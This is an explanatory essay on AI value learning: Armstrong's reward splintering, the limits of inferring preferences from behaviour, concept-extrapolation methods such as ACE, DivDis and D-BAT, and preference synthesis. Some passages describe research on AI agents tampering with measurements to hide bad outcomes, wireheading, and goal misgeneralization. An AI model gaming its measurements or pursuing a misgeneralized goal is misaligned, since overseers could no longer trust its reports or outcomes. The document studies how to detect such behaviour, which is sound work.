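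*Reward splintering for AI design* weights each rule by exp(−*d* − *c*), where *d* is the rule's misfit and *c* is its complexity. Suppose the video rule has *d* = 0 and *c* = 5, while the rule about real people has *d* = 1 and *c* = 7. The total penalties are 5 and 8, so the video rule gets e³, or about 20, times as much weight. These numbers are invented, but the video rule will get more weight whenever it fits better and is no more complex.

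Armstrong is still fairly hopeful about this case. A machine that understands the world well would know that the videos show real people with moods, so the intended rule should not be far down the list. It should certainly rank above a rule about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He suspects it comes second, so that a designer could exclude the video rule and get roughly what they want. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it. Even if he is right, the designer has to know that the top candidate is wrong, and neither the data nor the measure of simplicity shows that.

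### What behaviour leaves open

Watching people for longer would not be enough for a machine to learn what they value, so the problem is not just that the videos were poor evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that the machine already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. It then has to split this behaviour, written π, into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

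A man means to go to bed early but plays online chess until two in the morning. Most people would say he wants sleep and has poor self-control. At least four other accounts fit everything he does equally well.

| Pair | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*, *R*) | mainly to sleep | with poor self-control at night |
| (*p*_π, 0) | nothing | he would act this way whatever he wanted |
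| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | to do exactly what he does at each moment | he always picks what he wants most at that moment |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | to avoid exactly what he does at each moment | he always picks what he wants least at that moment |
| (−*p*, −*R*) | the opposite of what he seems to want | his usual planner, with its goals reversed |

A suitable planner can make any reward function fit any behaviour. Without some assumption about the planner, a machine therefore can't rule out any reward function, and whatever it does, there is one on which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

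The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity, *K*, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Take a program for any compatible pair. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the behaviour. A few more turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs in the middle of the table, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. So for some small constant *c*:

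*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(any compatible pair) + *c*

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify the man's biases in detail. A full account would have to include differences like one found in an experiment, where irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Even if it is wrong, simplicity can hardly separate what the man wants from its exact opposite, because the reversed pair in the last row differs from the sensible one by two minus signs.

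Program length depends on the programming language, so a simplicity test could in principle select the sensible pair. In a language that used a single character for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest. But whoever designed the language would already need to know which pair was sensible.

The choice between these accounts matters in practice, unlike the choice between physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two such versions of general relativity. No evidence could change the odds between them, and this is harmless because scientists can use either. The accounts of the chess player also make the same predictions about him, but a machine designed to help him would turn off his computer under one account and find him another opponent under its reverse.

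People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. One such assumption might be that regret the next morning usually indicates a mistake. This agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of survey questions changed people's judgements of their own values.

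The argument shows that something normative has to be added to the evidence, but a designer could supply it instead of the person's own meta-preferences. Meta-preferences also have to be inferred from evidence. When the chess player says he wishes he cared less about chess, his statement is another piece of behaviour, and a machine needs some assumption to treat it as a sincere wish. The proof also covers only what people do, which is why Armstrong, in his 2019 agenda, looks for preferences in people's mental models. Someone still has to say which parts of a mental model count as preferences and which as errors.

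### Do different learners find the same categories?

Some researchers think that the world supplies much of what simplicity lacks. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different minds that study the same world tend to arrive at the same categories, because those categories exist in the world. If so, "green" has an advantage over "grue" in any sensible vocabulary. A machine would also tend to form concepts of people, not just pixels, which would support Armstrong's hope about the videos.

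There is some evidence of convergence. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared the internal representations of 630 language and vision models with brain scans of people looking at pictures of natural scenes. The better a model performed, the more closely its representations tended to match the brain activity, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. However, a model can match the brain more closely than other models do and still categorize the world differently than people do.

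The wider claim is disputed. Researchers at MIT suggested that AI systems become more alike internally as they become more capable, perhaps because they are converging on a shared view of the world. In 2026, a team at EPFL, a Swiss university, re-examined this work. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that the team asked what the similarity scores meant and found a more complex picture.

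Others accept the convergence but explain it differently. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, compares it to how sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs came to look alike despite having very different ancestors. Learners that face similar pressures in similar surroundings often reach the same abstraction, but a change in a system's design or training could undo this. *An Ontology of Representations* goes further, arguing that today's systems are converging on the world at a human scale, as human instruments and theories present it. In a discussion of the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter objected that nobody has established an objective measure of what counts as a cluster of similar things. Another replied that information theory doesn't need clusters.

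The more cautious accounts suggest that the facts may not settle how to extend a splintered concept. Candidate extensions agree on familiar cases by definition, so it is unsurprising if learners trained on those cases agree on them too. The important test is a new case, such as lasting pleasant dreams, where the learners may disagree if their earlier agreement depended on similar surroundings.

### Natural or valued?

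Suppose the convergence is as strong as anyone hopes, and every capable learner finds that pleasant feeling is a single brain state with a clear signature, while "endorsing one's life" is a loose bundle of judgements that only humans group together. Pleasant feeling would then be the more natural category and, in that sense, the better successor to "happiness", but this would not give someone who would refuse the dream a reason to accept it.

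The changing definition of death supports keeping the two questions separate. A stopped heart is as natural a category as before, but it no longer marks the loss people care about.

People can decide to let the facts determine what a concept covers. Someone who wants to avoid poisons will probably want "poison" to cover whatever chemists discover to be toxic, even if it has been in their kitchen for years. The same person may not want neuroscientists to settle what counts as their happiness. Wanting one's values to follow natural categories is itself a meta-preference, and people may hold it for some concepts and reject it for others.

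## Can a learning system produce the rival extensions, and what picks among them?

If the facts don't determine how to extend a concept, a machine must at least have the right candidates available. Learning systems can now find a second candidate in simple cases. Researchers have shown this mostly with images that contain two clues to the same label, and they have usually picked the candidate themselves.

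### Smiling faces and stacked digits

Aligned AI released a benchmark called HappyFaces in 2022, based on Armstrong's example of faces with words written on them. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes its three sets of images. In the labelled set, the word on each face, "HAPPY" or "SAD", always matches the expression. The unlabelled set includes all four combinations of word and expression. The test set contains the four combinations in equal numbers. An algorithm has to use the first two sets to produce one classifier that goes by the expression and another that goes by the word.

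Which classifier is correct depends on whether the designer wanted to detect emotions or extract text. HappyFaces tests only whether an algorithm can produce both classifiers.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the expression and the writing conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the algorithm has few examples from which to learn that the two can differ. Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 per cent, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. A perfect score is 1, but 0.75 is a poor score, because two classifiers that both read the writing perfectly would achieve it. They would always be right about the writing and would be right about the expression half the time.

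One commenter thought this was really a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, recognise two of them from the labelled set, and then decide what to call the other two. The commenter listed two ways of doing this, but there are four:

| Image | By face | By writing | Happy if either | Happy only if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, "HAPPY" | happy | happy | happy | happy |
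| No smile, "SAD" | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Smile, "SAD" | happy | sad | happy | sad |
| No smile, "HAPPY" | sad | happy | happy | sad |

The last two rules fit the labelled images as well as the first two do. They look odd for faces, but a doctor might sensibly require two signs before making a diagnosis. HappyFaces excludes them because its designers had two features in mind.

Armstrong gave AXRP a simpler example, double MNIST, which uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image has either a zero above a zero, labeled "zero", or a one above a one, labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero would also be enough to get every label right, and so would hundreds of other pieces of the image.

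The unlabelled images determine which of these features matter. If they include many images of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "go by the top digit" and "go by the bottom digit". If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful candidates refer to the left and right halves. Armstrong said he had not thought of it this way before working on the images.

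The same would apply to happiness. New examples of people in lasting pleasant dreams would separate pleasant feeling (candidate A) from an endorsed life (candidate B). Examples of people who endorse their lives only because someone has deceived them would split B into what people endorse and what they would endorse if they knew the truth. Whoever selects the new examples therefore influences which candidates the machine produces, before anyone chooses between them.

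### Training classifiers to disagree

Ordinary training produces a single classifier, which usually relies on whichever feature is easiest to learn. Training several from different random starting points often produces near copies. DivDis and D-BAT, two methods presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, deal with this by training classifiers to give the right answers on the labelled images and different answers on the unlabelled ones. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced D-BAT, says the aim is to spread the classifiers across all the rules that fit the labels, so that at least one is close to the unknown correct rule.

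The methods differ in how much disagreement they train for. D-BAT penalises each unlabelled image by −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the two classifiers disagree about it, so the penalty is zero only if they disagree about every image. DivDis aims to make their answers statistically independent, so that one classifier's answer doesn't help predict the other's. If each classifier labels half the images happy, independent answers would differ on half of them.

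Suppose the face and the writing conflict in only 10 of 100 unlabelled images. The intended classifiers would disagree about those 10. DivDis pushes for 40 more disagreements and D-BAT for 90 more, all on images where the two features match.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured the effect of this mismatch. They used images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, so that in training every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, and then varied how often this pattern broke in the unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when the pattern always broke, and DivDis when it broke half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the pattern never breaks in the unlabelled images, neither method can do better than chance. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*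 (2026) similarly concludes that when a system learns from several labelled environments, even unlimited data may not identify the right feature if the misleading correlation is the same in all of them.

The choice of network mattered too. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered scores on standard tests by up to 20 points. With the same labelled images, Benoit and colleagues could select unlabelled images that made one type of network succeed and another do no better than chance, and others that reversed the result. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement.

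In all these tests, Benoit and colleagues assumed an "oracle" that always picks the best classifier the method has found. They consider producing candidates more critical than choosing among them, because a candidate that was never produced can't be chosen. Armstrong takes the same view. The experiments support it for images, where accuracy could collapse even when the oracle made the choice. But they can't show that choosing is easy, because the oracle's choices relied on the correct answers.

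### How ACE works

Aligned AI's method is ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that encourages disagreement on only some of the unlabelled images. Aligned AI partly funded the work and has a patent pending on the method.

ACE usually trains one network with two heads, which are final layers that each make their own prediction. Training goes as follows:

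1. Both heads learn to give the right answers for the labelled images.
2. For each unlabelled image, ACE calculates the probability that the first head would answer "happy" and the second "sad", and the probability of the reverse.
3. It selects the images with the highest probability in each direction, and trains the heads to disagree about those images more confidently.
4. It repeats this with new batches, gradually selecting more images.

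For instance, for a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, the first head might give "happy" a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3. The probability that the first answers "happy" and the second "sad" is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a smiling face with "HAPPY" written on it, the heads might give 0.95 and 0.9, which makes that probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. ACE will select the first image but not the second. This makes small accidental differences between the heads grow until one relies on the face and the other on the writing.

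The user sets a minimum mix rate, which determines how many images ACE selects. From a batch of 64, ACE selects 16 in each direction if the minimum is 0.5, and 3 if it is 0.1. If the true mix rate is below the minimum, ACE forces the heads to disagree about images where the two features match. If the true rate is above the minimum, two heads that have learned exactly the intended concepts incur no penalty. Daniels and colleagues prove that DivDis has this property only at one particular mix rate, and D-BAT only when the concepts always conflict.

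The proof doesn't guarantee that ACE will find the intended pair, since other pairs may also incur no penalty. For example, "happy if either" and "happy only if both" disagree about every conflicting image. They always disagree in the same direction, so the standard version of ACE rules them out by requiring disagreement in both directions. A second version, for data in which one kind of conflict is much rarer than the other, pools the two directions and so doesn't rule them out.

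ACE also tends to draw the boundary between categories where there are few images. Daniels and colleagues argue that human concepts probably have their boundaries in such gaps too, citing the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is reasonable for birds and backgrounds, but less obvious for pleasant feeling and endorsement, which both come in degrees.

### Six datasets and one set of birds

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets in which two concepts matched perfectly during training. One dataset was an artificial grid of points, two combined digits with other pictures, two used photographs of birds and celebrities, and one used pairs of sentences. They tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 in the unlabelled data, running each combination with three random seeds, and scored each method on how well its heads matched both concepts.

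ACE with a minimum of 0.1 did best when the true mix rate was 0.1, but got worse as the mix rate rose. ACE with a minimum of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly below that. DivDis and D-BAT did best at mix rates of 0.5 and 1.0 respectively, as the theory predicts. ACE works on a wider range of unlabelled data, but the user still has to know roughly how often the concepts conflict. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating this from the point at which raising the minimum makes the training penalty jump. This jump was a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on photographs, though they set the threshold after looking at the test results.

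A separate experiment used the original Waterbirds dataset, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. Unlike the six datasets, it includes some training images that break this pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Worst group" is each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

| Method | Bird type, average | Bird type, worst group | Background, average |
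|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 | 68.7 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is small, and DivDis's worst-group score varied by about 8 points between runs. The methods differ more in the last column. With a minimum of 0.5, ACE produced one head that recognised birds and another that recognised backgrounds almost as well, which is what a method for producing candidates should do.

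However, ACE did not identify which head classified birds and which classified landscapes. The researchers matched each head to a concept by comparing both heads with the correct answers for the test images. The 92.8 per cent is therefore the accuracy of a head that people had already identified as the bird classifier, and someone who wanted to sort landscapes would have kept the other head.

### When the task gives the answer away

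In one experiment, Daniels and colleagues could tell the heads apart without labels. The task was to detect tampering. A system learns from cases in which measurements correctly report whether an AI agent achieved a good outcome, and is then given cases in which the agent may have interfered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The two candidate concepts are "the outcome was good" and "the measurements look good".

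Tampering makes bad outcomes look good but never makes good outcomes look bad. So if the two heads disagree, the one that indicates a bad outcome must be tracking the real outcome. With this rule, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on one dataset and clearly beat two simpler methods on the other. The best existing method did better than ACE on both, but it learns from clumsy tampering that makes some measurements contradict others, and a more capable agent might tamper without causing such contradictions.

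People still supplied the rule by describing how tampering works. Armstrong hopes for a more general formula that would recognise any case of wireheading. He told AXRP that he gave this a 40 per cent chance, and that adding such a formula would build in his own judgement that wireheading is bad. No similar rule separates A from B, because a pleasant dream can be a life nobody would endorse, and people also endorse lives full of hardship.

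Another approach uses what a model learned before the current task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for models that pick up an unwanted trait, such as a harmful persona, during further training on a narrow task. The method assumes that the trait and the task were unrelated in the model's earlier, broader training. The link between them should then be more unexpected, given that training, than the task itself, and should change the model's weights more. The method looks for this larger change. It would probably not help with happiness, because pleasure and endorsement go together in most writing, so neither would stand out as unexpected.

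### One bit of advice in CoinRun

The coin game applies the same idea to an agent that acts. Armstrong and colleagues first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that just moved or jumped to the right, which got it in 55.50 per cent because the coin is often on the way.

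The ACE agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward, saving the images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the right one from two images, each scoring highly on a different candidate. After this single choice, the agent trained on the coin reward and got the coin in 71.70 per cent of the test levels. A "prudent" version that received no human answer and pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42 per cent.

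The prudent version of the agent needs no new reward information, as claimed, but the better result depended on a person choosing the reward. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this extra bit of information and say that the agent will eventually be able to make the choice itself, which they leave to later papers. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

Success rates alone don't show what an agent is pursuing, because an agent that misses the coin may just be bad at jumping. Armstrong and colleagues looked at individual levels. In one, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall for ever, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this more systematically in a maze game where a mouse should find cheese but may learn to go to a corner. After training, the researchers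 scored the agents as if the corner had been the goal. Agents that did badly at finding cheese scored well, so they were competently pursuing the wrong goal.

### Asking people for a few labels

A person can settle the coin problem with one answer because the machine already has both candidates and can find a case where they disagree. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied the same approach in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* to an old story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests on dark ones, and it sorted the images by brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier and picked out the unlabelled images on which the two disagreed most. A person needed to see only two of these images to tell that the second classifier was detecting tanks.

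A system with only one candidate extension may request labels for the wrong cases. The usual approach, active learning, has people label the cases a model is least sure about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows how this fails when the model has learned a misleading feature: it can be wrong and highly confident on exactly the cases that would expose the mistake. For example, a classifier that relies on brightness is highly confident in its label for a tank in the dark, so active learning will not select that image for labeling.

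A machine needs more answers to choose among more candidates, but if each question rules out half of them, ten questions are enough for about a thousand. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) offers a softer alternative that gives more weight to the heads that best fit a few labelled examples from the new setting, without retraining the network. This could also help when users want different things, since each user's examples would produce different weights. The machine would move towards A for someone who welcomes the lasting dream and towards B for someone who rejects it.

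That works for people who have made up their minds. Armstrong calls it a stopgap even for them, because he expects it to fail once machines are much more capable than the people they ask. If someone is undecided between A and B, a machine that acts on their answer will have set its goal by accident.

### From pictures to values

Armstrong told AXRP that he was using images as a toy version of the problem, to develop a theory that might eventually be solid enough for powerful systems. He never claimed that a method that works on images would also work on values. The experiments do show that fairly standard training methods can find a second reading of a label without anyone describing it, which was unclear beforehand.

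Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) also scaled up the idea in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, training five models on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Their method needs no separate unlabelled images because it encourages the models to disagree on training images that are hard for them to classify. One of the images that divided the models most was a comic-book drawing of a cowboy hat, which some labelled "comic book", a defensible answer.

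But disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because candidate extensions have to agree on the old cases. In one version of the method, the five models gave five different answers even to ordinary images like those in training, so they don't qualify, and at most one of them could be right about each image. In another version, the models gave an average of 1.36 different answers for ordinary images and more than 4 for images of unfamiliar kinds of object. That is closer to what concept extrapolation needs, although none of the available labels was correct for the unfamiliar objects. Rubinstein and colleagues also used an oracle to pick the best model in one of their tests.

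Daniels and colleagues trained two heads in every experiment, but values may need many more. Two heads can disagree in two ways, three heads in six, and ten heads in 1,022. If ten concepts conflicted in half of a batch of 64 images, those 32 images would have to cover 1,022 patterns of disagreement. Heads can also disagree over something irrelevant, such as the colour of a bird's beak, as long as they predict the training labels correctly. Daniels and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of their method.

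Armstrong returned to the problem in August 2026 with *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, which sets out a research plan in which a system would first recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters to its values, then establish which features to use, and then make a decision and criticise it. He warns that a large image model could now solve tests like the tank problem because it has seen so many tanks and forests. The test images would no longer be off-distribution, so success would be little evidence of concept extrapolation.

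Armstrong also thinks that extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts. Scientists could drop vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, when it stopped being useful. But a machine with the goal of avoiding human suffering has to keep the concept of suffering and extend it, which he says involves moral choices.

The image tests avoid those choices because their designers knew both concepts in advance and could put conflicting examples into the unlabelled data. Even the hardest target on HappyFaces gives the algorithm some conflicting examples before anyone relies on its answers. A machine that can create lasting pleasant dreams may have no examples of them until it makes the first one. Aligned AI eventually aims for a method that can detect a conflict from a single image, or from an image the machine only predicts. Even then, researchers could check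 the result only if they had correct labels for the new cases, as they did for the birds. People who are undecided about lasting dreams could not provide those labels.

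## How would meta-preferences choose among the candidates?

Someone undecided about the lasting dream still has many other preferences that bear on it. They may hate being lied to, enjoy long baths and wish they were less easily distracted. The synthesis procedure in Armstrong's 2019 agenda would combine such preferences into a utility function that also ranks cases the person has never judged, including the dream.

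### Collecting partial preferences

The procedure starts with partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in a person's own mental model that differ in only one respect. Examples are "I wish I were rich rather than poor" and "this is much worse if there are witnesses". Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute about someone who would like a friend to come along to a film. The person's model contains the film, the two of them and very little else, so almost nothing that happens elsewhere would affect the preference.

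People have only one or two of these models in mind at any moment. To find the others, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, which are brief events that would make a person think about something and judge it, such as a question from a friend or an item on television. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines a map *f* that assigns a pair (*M*, *J*) to every such event that could happen within, say, a week. *M* is the mental model the event would bring to mind, and *J* is the judgement the person would make within it. *J*(*S*, *S*′) is positive if the person prefers *S* to *S*′ and negative if they prefer *S*′, and its size is the strength of the preference. For example, if *S* is a friend believing false gossip and *S*′ is the same friend knowing the truth, someone who values honesty might set *J*(*S*, *S*′) to −1.

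No one could ask a real person all these questions, and the early ones would affect the answers to the later ones. So the machine has to estimate what the person would think if each hypothetical were the first they had been asked that week. The subject can be strange, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but the question must be short. Armstrong wants the person's initial reaction to a new problem, before a questioner can talk them into an answer.

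Some questions involve several preferences at once. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of sending ten firefighters into the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Someone might weigh lives, risk and religious feeling at length. A single thought, such as that no object of purely sentimental value is worth a life, gives the machine a simple preference that it can combine with others.

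The answers will also conflict. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The average answer is about 5.5, but answers vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, correctly, that the violin is handmade. The machine could take the average, but it has a reason to count some answers more than others if the person thinks they judge best in the evening, or regards their fondness for the word "handmade" as a weakness. These views about their own answers are meta-preferences, and they already affect the result at this stage.

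### From comparisons to a utility function

Next, the machine groups similar preferences and generalises them. A fear of being mugged might become a preference against violence and theft in every possible world, though this preference would still cover only one aspect of what the person cares about.

*Toy model piece #5* gives a rule for combining comparisons that don't quite fit together. If someone prefers *H* to *G* with weight *w*, the utility function *U* should ideally put *H* above *G* by exactly *w*. In its simplest form, the rule chooses the *U* that minimises the total squared error:

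Σ (*w* − (*U*(*H*) − *U*(*G*)))²

Suppose someone rates a walk 2 points above a film and a film 2 points above housework, but a walk only 1 point above housework. No utility function can match all three answers. The rule gives housework 0, the film 1 and the walk 2, so each comparison is off by 1.

Preferences about unrelated things need a common scale before the machine can add them. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong scales every utility function so that the gap between the best and the worst the person could achieve is 1. He says neither this method nor any other he knows has especially attractive properties. According to *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, the weights that then determine how much each preference counts should match the trade-offs people actually make. Setting them this way requires imagining people in situations far from their present ones.

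By default, the machine adds up preferences about the world. Armstrong expects this to resolve most contradictions, because few preferences are exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. He uses a smooth minimum for preferences about what kind of person to be, which he considers more fragile. The smooth minimum depends mainly on the least satisfied preference, so none can go badly unsatisfied.

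*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to this way of representing values, arguing that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. Armstrong wants a utility function for practical reasons. He told the Future of Life Institute that other kinds of preference tend to drift, depending on the order in which people meet their options. Someone might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then stop there after noticing that the next swap would take them back to the mousse. He would rather build something stable deliberately, and he points out that a utility function can be as complicated as the preferences require. That answers the worry about oversimplifying, but not the one about values that have no common measure.

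### What meta-preferences change

Most meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier version of the procedure, gives each value a weight and also records how far it endorses or opposes each of the others. In the simplest case, where one meta-preference *m* bears on one preference *p*, the new weight of *p* is:

max(0, weight of *p* + weight of *m* × endorsement of *p* by *m*)

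A preference's weight can't fall below zero, because opposing a preference is different from wanting the reverse. Someone who decides not to worry about their body weight no longer cares much about being slim, but they don't start wanting to be fat.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a robot that sorts bleggs and rubes. The robot has picked up some untidy preferences, such as disliking seeing objects move along the conveyor belt. It also has meta-preferences that it should treat bleggs and rubes symmetrically and that only preferences about the sorting bins should matter. The bin meta-preference is strong enough to give the conveyor-belt preferences zero weight. The symmetry meta-preference is weaker, so it makes the robot's preferences for bleggs and rubes more alike but not equal.

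Other meta-preferences change the method itself. For example, if the robot thinks preferences should count for less when their strength varies each time it is questioned, the machine subtracts each preference's standard deviation from its weight before combining them. *Toy model #6* also puts reasoning in this category. How far an argument should override a conflicting preference depends on how much the person wants to be guided by arguments, and few people want to change their minds every time they can't immediately find the flaw in one.

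In the summary given in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the machine sorts preferences by level, combines those at the highest level, and updates its procedure before moving down to the next level. Higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower-level ones. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person.

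Armstrong fixes a starting method in advance, partly because a system that lets people's meta-preferences change the method still needs a way to combine those meta-preferences. He also wants the system to always reach an answer, even for people who have never thought about how to combine preferences. In *A theory of human values*, he compares this to beginning the design of a racing car and leaving an AI to finish it. The AI may change a great deal, but he would like it to start with "four wheels, a cockpit and a motor". He admits that the choices are somewhat arbitrary and that meta-preferences can form loops, which the starting method has to break.

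Some of the defaults have large effects. For example, Armstrong would give less weight to partial preferences about extreme situations, however certain the person feels, because the usual links between concepts may have broken down there. A lasting dream is such a situation, so the machine should not rely much on someone's immediate reaction that it sounds wonderful or horrible. It should give more weight to what the person thinks about pleasure, honesty and achievement in ordinary life, and to their meta-preferences about these things.

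### The dream and the ordinary life

Suppose the machine has found that pleasant feeling (candidate A) has a weight of 0.7 for some person and an endorsed life (candidate B) a weight of 0.3. The lasting dream, option X, scores 10 on A and 0 on B. The improved ordinary life, option Y, scores 6 on A and 7 on B. Adding the weighted scores gives:

X: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0

Y: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3

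The machine would choose the dream. But suppose the person also has a meta-preference against being satisfied by illusion, with a weight of 0.3, and that it fully endorses B. It raises B's weight from 0.3 to 0.6:

X: 0.7 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 7.0

Y: 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.4

Now the machine would choose the ordinary life, and it would need only the person's opinion of illusions in general, not of the dream itself. The meta-preference didn't need to be very strong, since Y wins once B's weight exceeds 0.4. All this assumes that a point on A's scale is worth as much as a point on B's.

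It also assumes that the dislike of illusion is a meta-preference. It could be an ordinary preference for being in touch with reality, which would enter the sum as a third item instead of changing B's weight. If that preference scored X at 0 and Y at 10, a weight of just over 0.07 would be enough for Y to win. When Armstrong (2020) tried the method on his own ranking of the Star Wars films in *Preference synthesis illustrated*, he remarked that one of his supposed meta-preferences looked more like a standard preference. In the present example, the dislike of illusion favours Y under either classification, but a weak dislike could be decisive under one and not the other.

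Researchers can already let people correct a machine's estimates of their preferences. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, 2026) describes a method that expresses the inferred weights in plain language so that people can edit them. In head-to-head comparisons, participants preferred the profiles it produced and judged its predictions more accurate. A person could edit such a profile if the machine had overestimated how much they care about pleasure. The edit would have much the same effect as the meta-preference in the example, as long as the person knew what they wanted to change.

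### When a concept disintegrates

The concepts in partial preferences can splinter before the machine combines those preferences. Armstrong's example is a preference for "natural" products. The word has no clear meaning for many things that future technology might produce, but people who use it often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Armstrong calls such associations a web of connotations. These three ideas extend to new products better than "natural" does, so the machine can use them instead.

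It may not be useful to ask whether a steak grown in a tank from animal cells is natural. The machine could find out whether the steak is healthy and how much pollution its production causes, and the steak is plainly not traditional. If these three associations with naturalness conflict, the machine has to weigh them against one another, and meta-preferences can help with that. For example, someone may decide, on reflection, that they never cared about tradition for its own sake.

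Armstrong makes a similar point about people who oppose artificial genetic modification. Some of them might accept a plant with the same genes as a modified one if breeders had produced it by selection, because they object only to the technique. Others distrust any attempt to optimise living things and would reject both plants. The machine has to find out which concern explains the preference.

This is the part of the agenda closest to producing candidate extensions. The associations of "happiness" include pleasant feeling and an endorsed life, much as those of "natural" include health and tradition, so a machine that traced them could arrive at A and B. The sorting robot does something similar when it encounters a purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces. The colour is halfway between a blegg's and a rube's, so the robot turns to its next strongest association, the sharpness of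 the edges, and treats the object as closer to a rube. A robot with different associations might have treated it as closer to a blegg.

The robot could respond to purple cubes and eggs in three ways. It could ignore them, give itself half the usual reward for sorting them with the rubes or bleggs, or sort them into two additional bins. Armstrong leaves the choice to the machine-learning method, the designers' defaults or the robot's meta-preferences. Even in this toy example, where he invented the robot and everything it wants, the meta-preferences he gave it did not settle what to do with a new colour.

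### Population ethics

*Synthesising divergent preferences* gives a fuller example about how to value populations of different sizes. A person who has never thought hard about the subject has a vague preference for the largest total well-being, some egalitarian preferences, and many particular judgements drawn from history, novels and films. They also have a meta-preference for simple theories.

The machine predicts how this person would react to some well-known arguments. The mere addition argument begins with a happy population and adds people whose lives are worth living, which does not seem to make things worse. It then evens out well-being at a slightly higher average, which seems like an improvement. Repeating these steps leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller,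 very happy one. Armstrong's imaginary person accepts the argument but is repelled by the conclusion.

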